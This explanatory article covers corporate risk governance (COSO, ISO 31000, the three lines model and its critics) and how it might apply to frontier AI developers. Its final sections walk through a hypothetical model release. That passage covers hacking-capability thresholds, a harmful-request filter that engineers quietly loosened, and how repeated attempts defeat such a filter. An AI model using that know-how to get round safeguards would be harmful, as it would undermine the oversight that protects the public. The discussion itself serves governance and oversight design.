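# Enterprise risk governance and the three lines model in AI companies

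## What are the parts of risk governance in a company?

Risk governance is the division of authority over risk in an organisation. It covers who decides which risks to take, who challenges those decisions, who checks that the safeguards work and who oversees the whole system. Every company divides this authority somehow, if only by default. Large companies, especially banks, assign it to permanent offices with written procedures, and companies that develop AI now have to decide which of these offices and procedures to adopt. One added difficulty for them is that a serious AI accident could mostly harm people outside the company, while most of the procedures were developed to protect the company itself.

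### The basic roles

At the top of a company sits the board of directors, which the shareholders usually elect. The board appoints the chief executive, and in large companies many of its members have no other job there. It hands detailed work to committees of its own members. An audit committee deals with the accounts and the auditors, and a risk committee deals with the main dangers to the business, although smaller boards often give both jobs to one committee. The chief executive and the other executives form the management. A typical arrangement looks like this, with arrows for reports that go straight to a board committee:

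```
Board of directors
├── Audit committee  <── Chief audit executive ── Internal audit
├── Risk committee   <── Chief risk officer (second reporting line)
└── Chief executive
    ├── Heads of research, product and operations
    └── Chief risk officer ── Risk team
```

The heads of research, product and operations take risks as part of their ordinary work and are accountable for them. "Business leaders own risks because they own the outcomes", as Luttenton, Samp and Stone put it in *From Guidance to Action* (2026), a paper on everyday practice. The chief risk officer (CRO) owns few risks directly, but gives the company a consistent picture of how much risk it is running and challenges owners who play a risk down. Internal audit is a permanent function, independent of management, that tells the board whether risk management works. Its head, the chief audit executive, reports to the board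 or its audit committee, because an auditor whose career depends on the chief executive will find it hard to criticise a project the chief executive favours. A safety test that a development team runs on its own product is not internal audit, even though it happens in-house. The three lines model, which the next section describes, calls operating teams the first line, risk officers the second and internal auditors the third.

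Much of the shared vocabulary comes from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies, and the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO), which is funded by five associations of accountants, finance executives and internal auditors. Both draw the main line between managing risk and overseeing it. In ISO's *Risk management* (2018), top management is accountable for managing risk, and oversight bodies such as the board are accountable for overseeing how management does it.

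Oversight means supervising management without running the company. In COSO's *Enterprise Risk Management* (2017), the board's tasks include reviewing and challenging the proposed strategy, agreeing with management on how much risk to accept, and approving executives' pay. COSO (2013) had already made the board's independence from management a separate principle. A control is a measure that maintains or changes a risk, though ISO cautions that controls may not always have the intended or assumed effect. Assurance is a statement to the board or to outsiders, backed by evidence, that the controls work as claimed.

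Suppose an AI developer restricts access to its model weights, the files that hold a trained model. The restriction is a control, and the security team operates it. Internal audit provides assurance by testing a sample of former employees' accounts and reporting to the audit committee that some can still open the files. The committee exercises oversight by asking the chief executive why the accounts were still active and when the company will close them.

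### COSO: from internal control to strategy

Enterprise risk management (ERM) means managing all of an organisation's risks through one coordinated process instead of department by department. Without ERM, the lawyers watch lawsuits, the treasurer watches exchange rates and the engineers watch outages, and each may judge their own exposure to be moderate. Luttenton and colleagues warn that such "medium risks" can add up across projects to a material exposure that no single department would have noticed.

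COSO came to ERM from accounting, and its first framework, from 1992, dealt with internal control. COSO's definition, which IAS Plus' *COSO updates internal control framework* reproduces, describes internal control as a process that the board, management and other staff carry out to provide "reasonable assurance" of meeting objectives in operations, reporting and compliance. COSO says "reasonable" because it accepts that no system of internal control can be perfect. The process has five components: the control environment (the company's standards and tone), risk assessment, control activities, information and communication, and monitoring. For example, a company might require two people to approve any large payment, which is a control activity, and check each month that staff follow the rule, which is monitoring. The 2013 revision kept this structure and spelled out 17 principles beneath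 it. The framework is widely used largely because the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 led American listed companies to assess their financial controls against a recognised framework, and many chose COSO's.

Internal control takes the company's objectives as given. It can help a board check whether payments are properly approved, but it is little help in deciding whether the company should enter a dangerous line of business. COSO addressed that gap in 2004 with its first ERM framework, which built on its earlier internal control framework, according to Journal of Accountancy's *Risk Management* (2004). The 2004 framework had eight components instead of five. The new ones covered how a company sets objectives, identifies events that might disrupt them and chooses a response. Strategy joined operations, reporting and compliance as a category of objective. COSO also asked companies to keep risk within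 their risk appetite, the amount and kind of risk they are willing to take in pursuit of their aims.

By 2017 COSO had concluded that companies were considering risk too late, after they had already chosen a strategy. Its 2017 framework, which has five new components and 20 principles, has companies consider what might go wrong while they are still choosing. It also has them ask whether a strategy fits their mission and values, and what risks it brings that another would not. For example, a developer considering whether to publish a model's weights for anyone to download would, under the older approach, ask what could disrupt the release. Under the 2017 framework, it would also ask whether open release suits its mission and how the risks compare with those of keeping the model on its own servers. COSO asserts that the most significant causes of lost value lie in the areas covered by the two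 added questions, though its summary gives no figures for this.

*COSO From Cube to Helix*, from COSO sponsor Financial Executives International, describes the change as a move from preserving value to helping create it. This makes ERM more appealing to executives, and it also ties ERM more closely to the company's own success, which matters for the harms discussed below.

The 2017 framework did not replace the one on internal control, and companies may use both. IAS Plus' *COSO's Updated ERM Framework* describes adoption as voluntary. Practice lags well behind the documents. In a survey that COSO and the accounting firm Crowe ran for the 2026 paper, 54% of ERM programmes were seen as a compliance or assurance function and 28% as a strategic partner, while only 7% were fully integrated into decisions on strategy. These figures are the impressions of risk professionals, but 98% of respondents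 wanted ERM to have a larger strategic role, so they have no obvious reason to understate its current one. Only 20% reported high psychological safety in leadership discussions, meaning that people felt able to raise doubts without fear of the consequences. If people do not speak up, a CRO will not achieve much, even with an excellent formal structure.

Luttenton and colleagues describe a more specific obstacle in large, fast-moving and lightly regulated technology companies, where managers tend to see ERM as a layer of bureaucracy. One risk leader told them that without a regulatory "hammer", ERM has to show a return on investment, in competition with building more products.

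COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* (2026) adapts the 17 principles of internal control to systems that produce text, images or code. According to RSM's *COSO issues guidance on GenAI, governance and decision confidence* (2026), it focuses on AI risks that could undermine an organisation's operations, reporting or compliance. This makes it much more useful to a company that uses a chatbot to prepare its accounts than to the company that trained the model and has to judge what other people might do with it.

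### ISO 31000: one cycle for every kind of risk

ISO's guideline, ISO 31000, first appeared in 2009 and drew on an earlier standard from Australia and New Zealand. It describes a general method for any organisation and any type of risk, whereas COSO's texts grew out of financial control and are written mainly for boards and executives.

The method uses ISO's definition of risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". This is broader than the everyday meaning because it covers any deviation from what the organisation expects, good or bad. A training run that might finish two months early is therefore also a risk. More important, risk exists only relative to somebody's objectives, so the same outage is a grave risk to a hospital and a trivial one to a games studio. An organisation therefore has to state its objectives before it can assess its risks.

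In 2018 ISO shortened the text and put more weight on leadership by top management and on building risk management into governance from the start. The working core is a cycle. An organisation first sets its scope and its criteria, meaning how much risk of which type it may take. It then goes through four steps, which the case of stolen model weights can illustrate:

1. Identify. The developer finds and describes what might happen: an outsider breaks in, or an employee copies the files.
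2. Analyse. It estimates how likely each event is, how bad the consequences would be and how well the existing controls work.
3. Evaluate. It compares the result with its criteria and decides whether to act, to study the matter further or to leave things as they are.
4. Treat. It picks a response, carries it out and checks whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If it is not, the developer treats the risk again.

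ISO lists seven kinds of risk treatment. An organisation can avoid the risk by not starting or by stopping the activity, remove its source, make the event less likely, reduce its consequences, share the risk through contracts or insurance, or retain it by informed decision. It can also increase the risk to pursue an opportunity, which follows from ISO's neutral definition of risk. Consultation, monitoring and record-keeping accompany every step, and ISO expects organisations to revisit earlier steps as they learn more. ISO acknowledges that highly uncertain events are hard to quantify, which is a problem when the consequences are severe, and recommends combining several techniques. The section on risk registers discusses whether the usual tools can handle such events.

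ISO offers ISO 31000 as guidance on good practice and does not allow its use for certification, so no company can truthfully claim to be "ISO 31000 certified". ISO confirmed the 2018 text in 2023. By mid-2026, a third edition had reached the committee draft stage and the comment period had closed.

ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission jointly publish two standards that extend the method to AI. ISO/IEC 23894 follows the structure of ISO 31000 and adds guidance on AI-specific sources of risk. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an AI management system, including risk assessment and treatment, and companies can be certified against it.

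### Risk to the company and risk imposed on others

ISO describes its subject as "risk faced by organizations", and COSO makes management responsible for "risk to the entity". Both phrases focus on risk to the company itself, which is reasonable for most purposes. A warehouse fire, for example, mainly hurts the owner.

Company risk is the risk of loss to the company itself, through damaged property, lost customers, fines or lawsuits. Imposed risk is the risk of harm to everyone else. One accident usually causes both kinds of harm, though some accidents mainly hurt people who had no part in the company's decisions. The law shifts some of the harm back to the company by making it pay compensation, but it cannot shift all of the harm because a company cannot pay out more than it has.

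Suppose an accident has a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening in any year and would cost society $100bn, of which the company can lose at most $10bn. Suppose also that the company could prevent the accident entirely by paying $50m a year for a safeguard.

| | Society as a whole | The company |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if the accident happens | $100bn | $10bn |
| Chance per year | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
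| Expected loss per year | $100m | $10m |
| Cost of the safeguard per year | $50m | $50m |
| Net benefit of the safeguard per year | $50m | −$40m |

The safeguard's expected benefit is twice its cost for society but only a fifth of its cost for the company. Better estimates of the probability would not necessarily close this gap. Society gains from the safeguard whenever the yearly chance of the accident exceeds 1 in 2,000, but the company gains only when it exceeds 1 in 200. Between those figures, their interests conflict even if everybody agrees on the facts. Because the company's loss is capped, a larger accident also gives it no more reason to buy the safeguard. If the accident would cost society $1,000bn instead of $100bn, society's expected loss rises tenfold, while the company's stays at $10m.

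A calculation of expected company losses leaves out two motives for adopting the safeguard. First, a $10bn loss might end the company, and directors who fear ruin could pay more than $10m a year to avoid it. They would have to value the protection at five times its expected worth before the safeguard looked attractive, though some may do so. Second, employees and founders may care about the public for its own sake.

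Every part of the chart above could therefore do its job well and the company would still turn the safeguard down. The CRO correctly estimates the exposure at $10m a year, the chief executive declines to spend $50m on it, internal audit confirms that everyone followed the procedure, and the board agrees. The usual ways of showing that ERM is worth its cost also leave out losses that the firm does not bear. At a brokerage that Luttenton and colleagues describe, for example, the CRO won support by recording operational losses and reducing them, which visibly improved quarterly earnings.

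Both frameworks allow a company to take harm to others into account. ISO defines a stakeholder as anyone a decision can affect, and says that the case for treating a risk should consider the organisation's obligations, voluntary commitments and stakeholders' views as well as economics. Under COSO's approach, a developer whose mission includes public safety would have to treat a strategy that endangers the public as misaligned with its mission, however profitable. But under both frameworks the company writes its own criteria and mission, and outsiders have a say only as far as the company or the law gives them one. The committee behind ISO 31000 has a working group on "Societal risk management", which ISO lists separately from the group revising the guideline.

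## How does the three lines model divide the work, and what do its critics say?

COSO and ISO describe what a company should do about its risks but mostly don't specify who should do it. The three lines model gives operating managers, risk specialists and internal auditors different duties and different people to report to. The best-known version appeared in *The Three Lines of Defense in Effective Risk Management and Control* (2013), published by the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international association. By then, many companies employed risk managers, compliance officers, quality inspectors, fraud investigators and auditors side by side. According to the paper, these specialists could duplicate each other's work or leave gaps between them, and at worst would do little more than debate whose job a task was.

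### One control, from the support desk to the board

Suppose a software company holds records on two million customers, and its support staff can download them in bulk. A thief with a stolen password could do the same. The company therefore allows only 40 named employees to download more than 100 records at a time, and a team leader must approve each download.

The head of customer support owns this limit. Operating managers form the first line because they run the work in which the risk arises and can build controls into it. The head of support chooses the 40 employees, makes sure team leaders check the requests, and has to fix the limit if somebody gets around it. She reports on it through the ordinary management chain to the chief executive and then the board.

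The privacy team belongs to the company's risk and compliance staff, who form the second line. It helps write the rule, trains the team leaders and monitors the results. Say it reads the download log each month and notices that one team leader approved 300 requests in a week, most within seconds. It would challenge the head of support about this and, if nothing changed, take the matter to the CRO. It could also help redesign the approval step. This help is useful, but it means the team partly monitors its own work. The IIA therefore treated risk and compliance staff as part of management in 2013, and conceded that they "cannot offer truly independent analyses" to the board.

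Internal audit is the third line. It examines the work of both the support department and the privacy team, and it neither approves downloads nor writes the rule. Suppose the auditors try other ways to obtain customer records and discover that a sales-analytics tool will export all two million without approval or an entry in the download log. In their report, they would fault the head of support for the gap and the privacy team for relying on a single log. The chief audit executive would send the report to senior management and the board's audit committee.

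The IIA's current text, which dates from 2020 and had its wording updated in September 2024, includes several rules that protect this route to the board. The board hires and fires the chief audit executive, approves the audit plan and its resources, and can meet the chief audit executive without management present. Auditors also must not give assurance on anything they run or have recently run. If the chief audit executive had taken charge of the download limit, the board would need a qualified outsider to check it.

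The board sits outside the three lines. It decides how much risk the company may take and compares the reports it receives. If the chief executive reports that a limit is in force but the internal auditors report a way around it, the directors can ask why the reports differ. External auditors and regulators may examine the same control, but the IIA expected them to gather less information about risk than the company's own staff because their missions are narrower.

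### Origins and spread

Nobody has established who devised the model. Davies and Zhivitskaya (2018), in *Three Lines of Defence*, call its origins "opaque". Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, draws on their work to list several competing theories, which trace the model to the military, sport or quality control. He thinks it probably took shape in the late 1990s or early 2000s. In 1999 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for banks, suggested a similar approach to overseeing risk. The first explicit mention probably came in 2003, either in a report by the Financial Services Authority, then Britain's financial regulator, or in a paper by Roman Kräussl.

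The model was fairly obscure until the financial crisis of 2007–08, to which widespread failures of risk management contributed. Regulators then paid more attention to chief risk officers and board risk committees, and the Basel Committee and later the European Banking Authority recommended the three lines. Schuett reports that many risk professionals first heard of the model then. Banks therefore adopted it largely because their supervisors wanted it, before anyone had tested how well it worked.

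The IIA's 2013 paper offered the model to every kind of organisation. The IIA mostly wrote down what others already used, although Arndorfer and Minto (2015), in *The "four lines of defence model" for financial institutions*, describe it as having developed the model in 2013. The IIA adapted its diagram from guidance by European associations of auditors and risk managers on an EU company law directive. The paper also served internal auditors, the profession the IIA represents, by recommending an internal audit activity for all organisations, including small ones. It recommended that any organisation without one explain to its stakeholders how it would obtain adequate assurance.

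### The 2020 revision

The revision took 18 months and drew some 2,000 survey responses, according to *Board and Management Assume Pivotal Role as IIA Updates the Three Lines*, by the consultancy Treliant. Most visibly, the IIA dropped "of defense" from the model's name, explaining that decisions about risk are as much about seizing opportunities as about defensive moves (IIA, 2020). COSO had made a similar shift towards creating value three years earlier.

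| | 2013 paper | 2020 revision |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Duties for each line and a list of recommended practices | Six principles that each company adapts |
| What a line is | A group of functions, normally separate from the others | A role, which need not match a department |
| The board | Served by the lines, with few duties spelled out | Has its own roles, including setting risk appetite and overseeing internal audit |
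| Aim | Effective risk management and control | Creating value as well as protecting it |
| Risk and compliance staff | Part of management, with limited independence | Unchanged |
| Internal audit | Independent, with a reporting line to the board | Unchanged |

The separation of roles from departments matters most in practice. In 2013 the IIA held that risk management is normally strongest with three separate lines. It accepted combining them in exceptional situations, especially in small organisations, but wanted the board to know. Under the 2020 text, a company may blend operating and risk roles or keep them apart, and one person may hold both. The head of customer support could also act as her department's privacy officer and monitor her own download limit. She knows the work better than a central team would, and a small company may have nobody else to ask. But if she is careless or under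 pressure, nobody may notice until an internal audit, perhaps a year later.

As a partial safeguard, the IIA says companies can give the leaders of risk and compliance a direct reporting line to the board, as the law requires at some financial institutions. Even so, the revision is in tension with the earlier view of Britain's Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards, which wanted the lines kept separate. The commission concluded in 2013 that the model had failed partly because the lines were blurred, according to the Chartered Institute of Internal Auditors' *Risk management and internal audit*.

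The revision also partly addresses the difference between company risk and imposed risk. The IIA's 2020 principles require a company's activities to match the "prioritized interests of stakeholders", and the 2024 wording lists the public among possible stakeholders. The principles do not rank those interests, so a company may put its shareholders first.

### How many companies use it

Schuett cites two surveys. In the 2015 survey, 75% of 14,518 internal audit professionals in 166 countries said their organisation followed the model as the IIA had set it out. In the 2021 survey, 88% of 415 chief audit executives in Austria, Germany and Switzerland said they had implemented it. The share was 96% among financial institutions.

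These figures probably overstate how common the model is among companies in general. All the respondents worked in internal audit, so the results could not include companies without auditors, which by definition lack the third line. The 2015 percentage also appears to leave out people who did not know the model. Respondents judged for themselves whether their organisation followed it, and an auditor may answer yes because the company has a risk team and an audit department, even if the two do not work as the model requires. The difference between 75% and 88% is not evidence of growth, because the two surveys covered different countries and different ranks of auditor.

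Schuett concludes from them that most listed companies have adopted the model. The safer conclusion is that most organisations with an internal audit function say they follow it, and that nearly all financial institutions in the three German-speaking countries do. The largest technology companies were an exception in 2022, when Schuett found no mention of the model in their filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission.

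### Weak points in each line

Arndorfer and Minto wrote their critique for the Financial Stability Institute, part of the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks. They identify four weaknesses and illustrate them mainly with losses at UBS and Société Générale, two banks discussed in a later section.

The first weakness is that operating managers carry the basic responsibility for controls, but companies reward them mostly for revenue. A head of support whose bonus depends on closing cases quickly has a reason to resent every approval that slows a case down. Arndorfer and Minto suggest keeping bonuses small and paying them only to people who have first met a control objective. This could work for the download limit, because a company can count unapproved downloads. It is harder to do for a control that guards against a rare disaster, because careless and careful managers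 will both have clean records in most years. Arndorfer and Minto acknowledge that their proposal also leaves open how a bank should pay a trader who respects every control and earns the bank nothing.

Risk and compliance staff may also lack independence in practice. On paper, most risk functions report to the board, but day to day they deal with senior management, and over time they may come to share the risk-takers' views. The IIA's current text describes these staff as "never fully independent from management", whatever their reporting lines, and relies on internal audit for a more independent view. A direct line from the CRO to the board helps only if the directors use it. Arndorfer and Minto complain that such formal lines already exist but daily practice bypasses them.

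Even an independent risk team may not understand the business well enough to challenge it. People who can value a complex financial product usually earn more and hold more senior posts in the business that sells it. At Société Générale, control staff repeatedly queried irregular trades but did not press hard enough when the trader gave them false answers. One remedy would be to pay risk staff more. Banks have also tried placing risk controllers inside the business units, where they learn the products first-hand, but this puts them beside the people they are supposed to challenge and may make them less independent.

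The fourth weakness is in internal audit. Auditors cannot examine everything, so at least once a year they use their own experience to judge where the risks are highest and plan their audits accordingly. If nobody on the audit team knows how the sales-analytics tool works, the plan may well leave it out, and the route around the download limit stays open. Auditors can also report too slowly. At UBS, they found weaknesses at the critical trading desk but took months to finalise their report. The IIA's current text lets auditors draw on the work of other assurance providers, which widens their view somewhat. Arndorfer and Minto go further and would include outsiders in the model itself.

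Schuett replies that such criticisms deserve to be taken seriously but do not call the whole model into question. This is fair on pay and skill, which a company can improve without moving anyone to a different line, but less convincing on independence. The model deliberately places risk staff within management so that they can help shape decisions, and a company cannot remove the resulting conflict by following the model more faithfully.

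### Shared responsibility, cost and missing information

Other critics object to having several lines at all. Davies and Zhivitskaya report the argument that spreading responsibility for risk this way reduces accountability or, in their words as quoted by Schuett, that "when there are several people in charge—no one really is". They also ask whether the model gives a false sense of security.

For example, suppose one diligent team misses 20% of improper downloads. Three equally diligent teams, checking independently, would together miss only 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. But if each team relaxes because it knows two others are checking, and so misses 60%, together they miss 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 21.6%, slightly more than the single diligent team.

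The IIA answers that responsibility was never shared equally, because in both versions of the model operating managers remain responsible for managing the risk, whoever else monitors it. If customer records leak, the head of support is still responsible even if the privacy team read the log. Defining roles this way doesn't ensure that people act accordingly, and the Parliamentary Commission wanted something firmer. It recommended making particular non-executive directors personally responsible for protecting the independence of the control functions.

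Another, more ordinary complaint is cost, since extra layers of oversight take up staff and slow decisions. Banks told Risk.net, a trade publication, that risk controllers in the business units had been expensive and had left the first line top-heavy. According to its article *The three lines of defence*, HSBC, Deutsche Bank and Santander were among many banks that had revised their versions of the model, either by adding intermediate lines or by assigning staff to lines by what they do instead of by department. Proponents quoted in the article reply that the model can prevent serious breaches such as unauthorised trading, provided that banks implement it properly and heed its warnings. If they are right, preventing one scandal could pay for many controllers, but the article's evidence for their claim is bankers' opinions.

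Daisley, McGuire and colleagues at Oliver Wyman make a broader version of the same defence in *Whose Line Is It Anyway?* They argue that firms adopt the model half-heartedly, get poor results, and then take those results as confirmation of their low opinion of it. This is plausible, and firms that only redraw their organisation charts should expect little. But defenders can also blame any failure on poor implementation afterwards. To make the claim testable, they would have to say in advance what proper implementation looks like, and then compare firms that meet the description with firms that do not. The Chartered Institute of Internal Auditors was more modest in a 2017 paper, quoted in ICAS's *Internal audit*, which called the model "not a silver bullet" and added that much depends on the standing, scope and resources of the audit function.

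The objection about information is the most concrete: the privacy team sees only what the support department shows it.

Schuett takes this point from Zhivitskaya's doctoral thesis, *The practice of Risk Oversight since the Global Financial Crisis* (2015), which draws on more than 60 interviews and 17 weeks inside major financial institutions in London. Zhivitskaya calls the three lines an "idealised framework" and found that getting accurate and complete information to the people who oversee risk was a continuous struggle.

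Suppose one in ten improper downloads goes through the sales-analytics tool, which the download log does not cover. If all three teams read only that log, they will miss at least 10% of improper downloads however hard they work. Three independent checks would have missed 0.8%.

An obvious solution is to let the privacy team read the database's own records instead of the support department's log. The IIA insists that internal audit have "unfettered access" to people, resources and data, but its principles contain no equivalent right for risk and compliance staff. A company can grant that right itself, but it then needs risk staff who can interpret raw technical records, which brings back the problems of skill and cost.

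### Four lines or five

Arndorfer and Minto propose a fourth line for banks and insurers, made up of external auditors and the supervisory authorities. The IIA had noted in 2013 that outside bodies could count as additional lines. Arndorfer and Minto add regular exchanges of information between internal auditors, external auditors and supervisors. A supervisor would still inspect internal audit, but would also share what it knows about risks with the auditors as an equal. Arndorfer and Minto suggest that the supervisor assign different staff to these two jobs, since auditors may hesitate to confide in the person who evaluates their work.

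The fourth line would mainly help with internal auditors' narrow view. Outsiders have seen other companies and may recognise a danger that the company's own auditors have never encountered. Supervisors would in turn hear about problems earlier. It would do much less about bonuses in the business units or risk staff's daily dependence on management.

The proposal has considerable drawbacks, many of which Arndorfer and Minto describe themselves. A supervisor that takes part in a bank's internal controls may start to influence its strategy and then struggle to judge the result objectively. Confidential information about one bank could reach the auditors of another. Internal auditors would need legal protection before they could safely pass on what they know. Poorly written disclosure rules could also worsen moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else shares the burden.

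External auditors also have weaknesses. Arndorfer and Minto cite a 2014 survey of audit inspections at systemically important financial institutions, in which inspectors found shortcomings in the testing of internal controls in 27% of the audits inspected. Such a finding means that the auditor's work fell below the expected standard, though the accounts may still have been correct. The Swiss supervisor delegated on-site examinations of banks to external audit firms. The International Monetary Fund objected that the banks paid these firms, and preferred payment from a bank-financed fund administered by the supervisor. A fourth line also requires a supervisor with legal powers and expert staff, which many companies outside banking lack.

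The five lines of assurance model adds lines from the top of the company rather than from outside it. Several scholars and organisations developed it gradually, and Leech and Hanlon described it in 2016. The usual version counts the chief executive's team and the board as separate lines, alongside operating units, specialist staff and internal audit. The IIA concedes in a note to its current text that the board's roles also constitute a line, but it kept the old numbering to avoid confusion.

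Suppose the chief executive exempts an important business partner from the download limit. The head of support and the privacy team both work under the chief executive and may keep quiet, and internal audit may not review the exemption for months. If the chief executive's team is a line of assurance, it must report the exemption directly to the board. But the board still depends on that report being honest, and making the board a line does not give anyone the job of checking it. Schuett also relays Davies and Zhivitskaya's warning that more lines would over-complicate the model, and that firms and regulators have little interest in changing its structure.

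## Would the three lines model suit a company that builds frontier AI?

Most of the evidence about the three lines model comes from banks. Frontier AI developers, which train general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability, differ from banks in several ways that matter for the three lines model. In 2022, Schuett found only brief suggestions for using it at AI companies, so he worked out a detailed version. He focuses mainly on harm to individuals and society and discusses risks to the company only briefly.

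### Who would fill each line

Schuett distinguishes medium-sized research laboratories, as DeepMind and OpenAI were at the time, from large technology companies such as Google and Microsoft.

| | Research laboratory | Large technology company |
|---|---|---|
| First line | Senior researchers who lead individual projects | Managers who lead individual AI products |
| Second line | A new risk team, or risk duties for people in other teams, plus legal and compliance staff | The existing risk team with wider duties, plus legal and compliance staff |
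| Third line | A new internal audit team, or at least one person | Part of the existing internal audit team |

The executive in charge of research or product development would be ultimately responsible for the first line. Schuett advises against splitting this responsibility between two executives, since each might then leave the work to the other. For the same reason, he would rather widen the duties of a large company's existing risk team than set up a separate one for AI. This would be a big change, because these teams mostly worry about lawsuits and the company's reputation.

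Schuett thinks companies should generally avoid making technical safety researchers the second line, even though these researchers know the most about how models fail. He observes that safety, ethics and policy teams rarely see themselves as responsible for risk management. He places a legal team in the first line if it decides how the company complies with the law and in the second if it only advises, which suggests a useful test for other teams.

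### Schuett's three arguments

Schuett argues, first, that the model would close gaps in coverage. A gap opens when nobody is responsible for a risk, or when two teams each assume the other is handling it. Naming an owner for every risk, and having auditors look for risks without one, should reveal some gaps. These gaps may, however, be rare or concern only minor risks. Schuett points to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of failures that includes several moderate and severe cases, but admits that there are no public data on how many of them began with a gap. An incident can also happen because the person responsible for the risk made a mistake.

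His second argument concerns practices that look good on paper but don't work. A company might require researchers to assess a model's impact on society under a rule they can easily get around. Internal auditors would look for such failures and report them to the board. One objection is that companies already take great care when the stakes are high, as with the long assessments before major releases. Schuett accepts this for obvious dangers, but not for cases where somebody slips up or deliberately evades a safeguard. Companies may also reply that some of their staff already do this kind of checking. He answers that this isn't their main job and they aren't independent of management. He considers finding ineffective practices one of the best reasons to adopt the three lines model, provided that the auditors are able and willing to find fault.

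The third argument is that directors depend on executives for information about the executives' own work, and internal audit would give directors another source. External auditors could also do this, but they may lack context, companies may not show them secret projects, and they usually assess the company at a single point in time. Schuett therefore wants both. He also considers the complaint that internal auditors in other industries often step in too late or side with management, and attributes this to how companies set up the function. That may be right, but an AI developer setting up its first audit team could easily make the same mistakes. He acknowledges that his whole case rests on plausibility, because he found no robust evidence to test it against.

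### What experts and later proposals added

For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) asked 92 experts in spring 2023 what companies that aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) should do, and 51 responded. The respondents rated 50 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

| Practice | Average rating |
|---|---|
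| Risk assessment before release | 1.9 |
| Audits of models by third parties | 1.8 |
| Board risk committee | 1.4 |
| Chief risk officer | 1.4 |
| Internal audit team that reports to the board | 1.3 |
| Enterprise risk management framework | 1.0 |

A rating of 1.4 is about average for the survey, since the mean across all 50 statements was 1.39 and every statement had a positive score. The experts supported the offices that make up the three lines, but they supported testing models more strongly. On enterprise risk management, 25.5% answered "I don't know", although the statement was about a framework focused on the company's impact on society. Schuett and colleagues suspect that many respondents had never heard of the frameworks it named. One respondent suggested adding the three lines model to the list of practices.

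Based on public information, the leading developers seemed at the time to have no board risk committee, chief risk officer or internal audit team for these risks. Their progress since then, described in the next section, has been uneven. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), for example, found no mention of a central risk function in Microsoft's safety framework.

A fuller design appeared in 2025. Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, divide risk governance into six parts:

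- decision-making, with a named senior owner for each risk, rules for go/no-go decisions and a fast route for raising urgent problems;
- advice and challenge, from a chief risk officer and a central risk team;
- culture, including whether staff can report problems without punishment;
- oversight by the board or a similar body;
- audit, both internal and external;
- transparency about risks to society, the governance structure and incidents.

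Most of this fits the three lines, but the model has no line for culture or transparency. Campos and colleagues also insist that the chief risk officer own no risks and make no risk decisions, a separation that the Institute of Internal Auditors made optional in 2020.

### One release decision

Suppose a developer has trained a model that is good at finding flaws in software. The developer's rules pair two measures, as Campos and colleagues recommend. The key risk indicator, a measurable proxy for the level of risk, is the share of 200 hacking tasks that the model can solve. The key control indicator, a measurable proxy for how well a safeguard works, is the share of harmful requests that a filter blocks. If the model solves 60% of the tasks, the developer can't release it unless the filter blocks at least 95% of harmful requests.

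The research team finds that the model solves 114 tasks, or 57%, and proposes to release it in two weeks with a basic filter. If the tasks are a random sample of what attackers might try, the margin of error is about seven percentage points, so the true figure could be from 50% to 64%. The team also gave the model only one attempt at each task, so it could easily miss how much better the model would do for an attacker who kept trying. The team has little reason to check, because a higher score would delay the release.

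The second line, led by the chief risk officer, questions the result and asks for a retest with better tools and several attempts per task. The model now solves 66% of the tasks, so the stricter rule applies. The safety researchers strengthen the filter and report that it blocks 97% of harmful requests. The chief risk officer accepts the figure, and the chief executive prepares to go ahead. But the researchers who built the filter also wrote the test requests, and the risk staff may not know enough about hacking to think of other requests to try.

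Internal audit checks the evidence behind the 97%. The auditors find that engineers loosened the filter after the test, because it was refusing too many ordinary programmers, and that the current version blocks only 91%. They report this to the board's audit committee. But if they only check whether the company follows its rules, they could miss that the 95% rule may itself be too weak. If each harmful request has a 5% chance of getting through and the attempts are independent, an attacker who tries 20 times has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once.

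The board normally leaves releases to management, but it can intervene when the reports conflict. Here it tells the chief executive to wait until the filter meets the rule. The board could still miss two dangers that nobody reported to it. First, the company's own engineers may already have been using the model for months. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that little is known about how developers decide on such internal use. Second, the paper finds that developers tend to judge risks one at a time and often don't specify how to add them up, so a board could approve five risks that are each acceptable but whose total it would have refused.

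### Where the fit is doubtful

In the example, internal audit finished before the release. But a developer may release models only months apart, while auditors often plan their work a year ahead and take months to report. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, puts AI capability cycles at weeks to quarters. At that pace, an audit could describe a model the company has already replaced.

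Campos and colleagues reply that developers can do most of the work before the final training run. They can model the risks, set thresholds and prepare safeguards early. To estimate which thresholds the model will cross, they can use scaling laws, which predict performance from the size of a training run. Only measurement and a search for unexpected dangers would remain, and the early work would face less pressure from a release date. This answers much of the objection, but early work could not have caught the engineers who loosened the filter at the last moment, so auditors would also need to briefly check the final version.

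The lack of a loss history is harder to deal with. A bank can compare its forecasts of ordinary losses with years of records, but a developer that puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1% a year has almost nothing to check that estimate against. If the true chance were 5%, the developer would still have a 77% chance of going five years without a catastrophe, so the board could learn very little from a clean record. Ziosi and colleagues note that developers may have to rely on expert judgement instead, but that researchers have barely studied its limits for frontier AI.

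The three lines can check the steps that lead to a disaster, even if they cannot check the final probability of one. For example, Campos and colleagues suggest asking experts which hacking task a model must be able to perform to raise a criminal group's chance of getting malware into a large company by 10 percentage points. Risk staff can then test for that task, and auditors can examine how the experts reached their answer. These checks do not make the overall estimate reliable, and Campos and colleagues concede that it remains difficult to quantify the link between capabilities and risks.

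Safety researchers are hard to place in the three lines model because they build safeguards and are often the only people who can judge them. If they belong to the first line, the second line may not understand the safeguards well enough to challenge them. If they belong to the second line, they check their own work. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) leaves the division of work between safety teams, auditors, outside evaluators and the board to future research.

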